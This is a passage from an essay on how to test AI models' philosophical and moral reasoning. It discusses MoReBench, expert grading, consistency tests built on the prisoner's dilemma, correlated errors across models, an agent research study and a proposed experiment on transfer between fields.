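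Expert ratings can separate the quality of an argument from its conclusion fairly well, except where the argument relies on an intuition. But Cooper alone rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the raters may share assumptions that other philosophers would reject. A model could also get many comparisons right without understanding the arguments, just by recognising the experts' style, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the experts' own long ones are nearly always strong.

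*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning by checking what a response covers. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model judges which criteria a response meets. Most of the published scores are for the tested model's chain of thought.

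These scores had almost no relationship to the models' scores in mathematics, code, general knowledge or user preference (correlations from −0.245 to 0.216). The largest model in a family never scored highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is strong in mathematics competitions, met only 27% of the criteria for weighing moral considerations against one another, while a much smaller Qwen model met 65%. In one dilemma, Gemini's response didn't mention that relying heavily on an AI chess tutor could stop students from learning to think for themselves, and so harm their tournament results.

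This is weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that mathematical ability carries over to moral reasoning. The study covered only 14 models, and with a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The test also rewards models for writing more, since a longer text will usually meet more criteria. And Gemini's score was probably based on a summary of its chain of thought, which may have left out points from the full version. When the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model did best in four of the five families, though the correlations with other benchmarks remained negligible.

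Cooper and colleagues' results are probably better evidence on whether general ability helps, because a model can't improve its score just by mentioning more considerations. They would be even more useful if other groups of philosophers had rated the same critiques.

*MoReBench* also tested whether its criteria favoured one side by having experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which did not differ significantly. That makes the test fair, but it also means a model could score just as well while defending the wrong conclusion.

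In a companion test, models had to reason according to a particular moral theory. They scored about 65% with utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, and 57% to 58% with Aristotle's virtue ethics and David Gauthier's theory, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. Like the capability questions in DTBench, this test measures how well a model applies a theory, whether or not the theory is true.

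It isn't clear that models grade arguments well. *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 existing tests of argumentation, found that judging the quality of arguments was the hardest of five skills for language models. It also found that a chain of thought helped most with this skill, which fits poorly with Cooper and colleagues' results. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* warns that training a model to score well with such a grader would also move it towards the grader's existing views.

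Experts could instead grade models' philosophical writing without knowing who wrote it. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes research that compared text from GPT-3, released in 2020, with the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Non-specialists found the imitation convincing, but professionals could detect subtle differences. But telling two authors apart is different from judging which reasons better, and GPT-3 is far weaker than today's models. Bentham's Bulldog considers current models worse at philosophy than PhD students but better than most undergraduates. This is the impression of one reader who knew which answers came from a model.

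### Rewording and linking questions

Kundu and colleagues' experiment shows how a test can catch a mistake even when no one knows the right answer. They had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma after telling each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%.

Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as you. An evidential decision theorist would compare

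cooperating: 3p

defecting: p + 5(1 − p)

Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A causal decision theorist would defect at every value of *p*, because your choice doesn't affect the other player's. Neither theory recommends cooperating when the other player is fairly similar to you and defecting when they are almost identical.

Yet this is what Claude Haiku 4.5 did. It cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and then less and less, until it was always defecting. Six of the other models never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%, with the switch to full cooperation coming somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout. The test therefore counts against Haiku on either theory, but it can't tell us whether GPT or the six were right. (The researchers sampled each decision only ten times, so the exact percentages are rough.)

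The researchers found more problems when they changed the wording. Some models cooperated much less when told how different the players were instead of how similar. Three models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were just random noise.

Larger models may do better. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) cites research in which the leading models were fairly coherent, although their stated beliefs didn't always match their behaviour. It also examines whether developers can train small models to recognise the same decision in different wordings. But training directly for consistency would make the test less informative, because a model might learn to avoid contradicting itself without getting better at finding the truth.

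Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is in claims that are logically linked. At least one of the four claims about populations A, B and Z is false, so the chances that each is false must add up to at least 100%. A model that is 90% confident in each claim gives each only a 10% chance of being false, which adds up to 40%, so it must be too confident in at least one of them. Researchers could turn any impossibility proof in ethics into a test like this. But a model could pass by rejecting any one of the claims and being certain of the others.

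*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) proposes a test in which a model states its position, faces a philosophical challenge and then a counter-argument from a rival authority, and says whether it has changed its mind. The test could expose models that agree with whoever spoke last. But philosophers are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good argument. To tell good revisions from bad ones, someone would have to judge the arguments, which raises the same difficulties as expert grading.

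### When models agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if very different ways of training AI philosophers led to similar answers, this would be evidence that the answers were true. The reasoning is sound if the models make mistakes independently. Suppose five models each have a 70% chance of being right on a two-sided question. All five will be right 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵) and all five wrong 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so when they all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time.

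Now suppose that something in the training data misleads every model into the same wrong answer on 20% of the questions, and that on the rest each model is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each model is still right 70% of the time overall. All five will be right on about 41% of questions and all five wrong on about 20%, so when they all agree, they are right only about 67% of the time. Their agreement is therefore slightly worse evidence than a single model's answer. Adding more models makes this worse, because they become less likely to all be right on the other questions but still all agree on the wrong answers to the misleading ones.

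Evidence from subjects with answer keys suggests that models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes pairs of answers to difficult science questions in which at least one model is wrong, and calculates the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. If at least one of two models is wrong on each of 20 questions, and both give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, their score is 0.6.

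*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but without the answer key, nobody could have known which model to trust.

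A model's agreement with itself can be misleading too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and found that agreement was a weak sign of correctness. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. A smaller, exploratory check found that GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. These models are no longer among the best, but the finding that more accurate models share more errors gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear.

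The models' agreement about Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty is weak evidence that their answers are right, because they were probably trained on mostly the same arguments. A two-sided question also has only one wrong answer, so models that all get it wrong will agree as completely as models that all get it right.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the models were trained on largely separate bodies of writing, but that would be hard to arrange because models need so much text.

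### Research judgement outside philosophy

Research often requires people to judge whether a question has been answered well enough, which no automatic check can do. Philosophy requires this too, but experts can usually agree on whether a piece of research is poor. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each agent had six days, a budget of $3,000 for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.8, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what each agent produced.

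The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The main problem was judgement. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned the ambitious ones after small and inadequate tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal could work, which a reviewer compared to proof by example. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, and in about fifteen rounds of self-review they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded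 by adding caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models may also do better. Still, the result is a fairly direct example of an AI having strong skills on checkable tasks without the judgement that an open-ended task needs. The original authors had spent months on the same questions and could see that the papers failed to answer them. But a philosopher who asked an agent to solve a problem in population ethics might get an equally polished paper and have much more trouble telling whether it was any good.

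### Withholding a field's answers

The most informative test of transfer would treat a field with checkable answers as if people couldn't check them. Developers would train a model without using those answers, ask it the field's questions, and only then check its responses.

A suitable field should need judgement as well as logic. One option is predicting which findings in psychology will hold up when other researchers repeat the experiment. Informed people often disagree about this in advance, and they have to weigh how plausible a claim is as well as how well the study supports it. The experiment could go as follows:

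1. Choose several hundred published studies that nobody has yet tried to repeat, so that no model can have read the results.
2. Make three copies of one model. Train the first on mathematics and code with RLVR. Train the second on the results of earlier attempts to repeat other psychology studies. Give the third the same amount of training on something unrelated.
3. Teach all three copies to answer in the same format, so that a gain in the score doesn't just reflect better formatting.
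4. Record each copy's predictions for the chosen studies.
5. Have researchers repeat the studies, then mark the predictions once.

The share of the possible gain that came from mathematics and code would be

transfer = (mathematics copy − unrelated copy) ÷ (psychology copy − unrelated copy)

Suppose the copy with unrelated training is right about 58% of the studies, the mathematics copy about 64% and the psychology copy about 73%. The mathematics copy's gain is then 6 points and the psychology copy's is 15, so the result is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. But with 400 studies, the standard error on the six-point gain would be about 3.4 points if the copies' errors were unrelated, so the gain could easily be luck. The researchers would want to use more studies or repeat the experiment in several fields. If they change the training after seeing the results, they shouldn't test again on the same studies, because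 they would then be using the answers they were supposed to withhold.

By testing several fields, researchers could also see whether transfer weakens as a field becomes less like mathematics. They might compare psychology with history, where newly opened archives could settle some disputes about the causes of events. If transfer were strong in engineering, weak in psychology and absent in history, expecting much of it in ethics would be optimistic.

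The same experiment could test methods for judging philosophy. Experts would rate each copy's reasoning before anyone knew the results and without knowing which copy wrote it. Researchers would also reword the questions and measure how often the copies contradicted themselves or agreed with one another. They could then check which of these measures had identified the most accurate copy. If the experts strongly preferred the mathematics copy's reasoning but it was no more accurate than the copy with unrelated training, philosophers would have good reason to distrust their own preference for its essays. The experiment could also include copies trained by a ladder of judges or with different epistemic constitutions, to test how well each method works without access to the answers.

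A stricter version would also remove every replication report from the original model's training data. Philosophy has no such reports, so a model trained on thousands of them has had help that isn't available for open philosophical questions. Removing them would be expensive, because developers would have to train a new model from scratch, and they might still miss some reports. Other texts would also contain hints, because many psychologists have changed what they say about a finding in response to a failed replication without mentioning the failure.

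Even a very good result would leave the main question about philosophy open. It would show that a model can become more reliable in a field without being rewarded for correct answers there. But psychologists have run experiments for more than a century, and their writing reflects what they found, so a model can pick up sound judgement about psychology from it. It is unclear whether anything has ever corrected moral philosophers' intuitions in a similar way. If nothing has, a model might learn to reason very well from what philosophers have written about populations A, B and Z and still give up the wrong claim.

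A poor result would be easier to interpret. If training on mathematics and code didn't help a model predict which psychology findings would hold up, there would be less reason to expect it to help with population ethics, where the model would have even less to learn from. A poor result still wouldn't rule out transfer to philosophy, since following a long argument matters more there than in predicting an experiment. Researchers can run the test only in fields where they can eventually check the answers, so the test can't include questions where nobody knows what a correct answer would look like.
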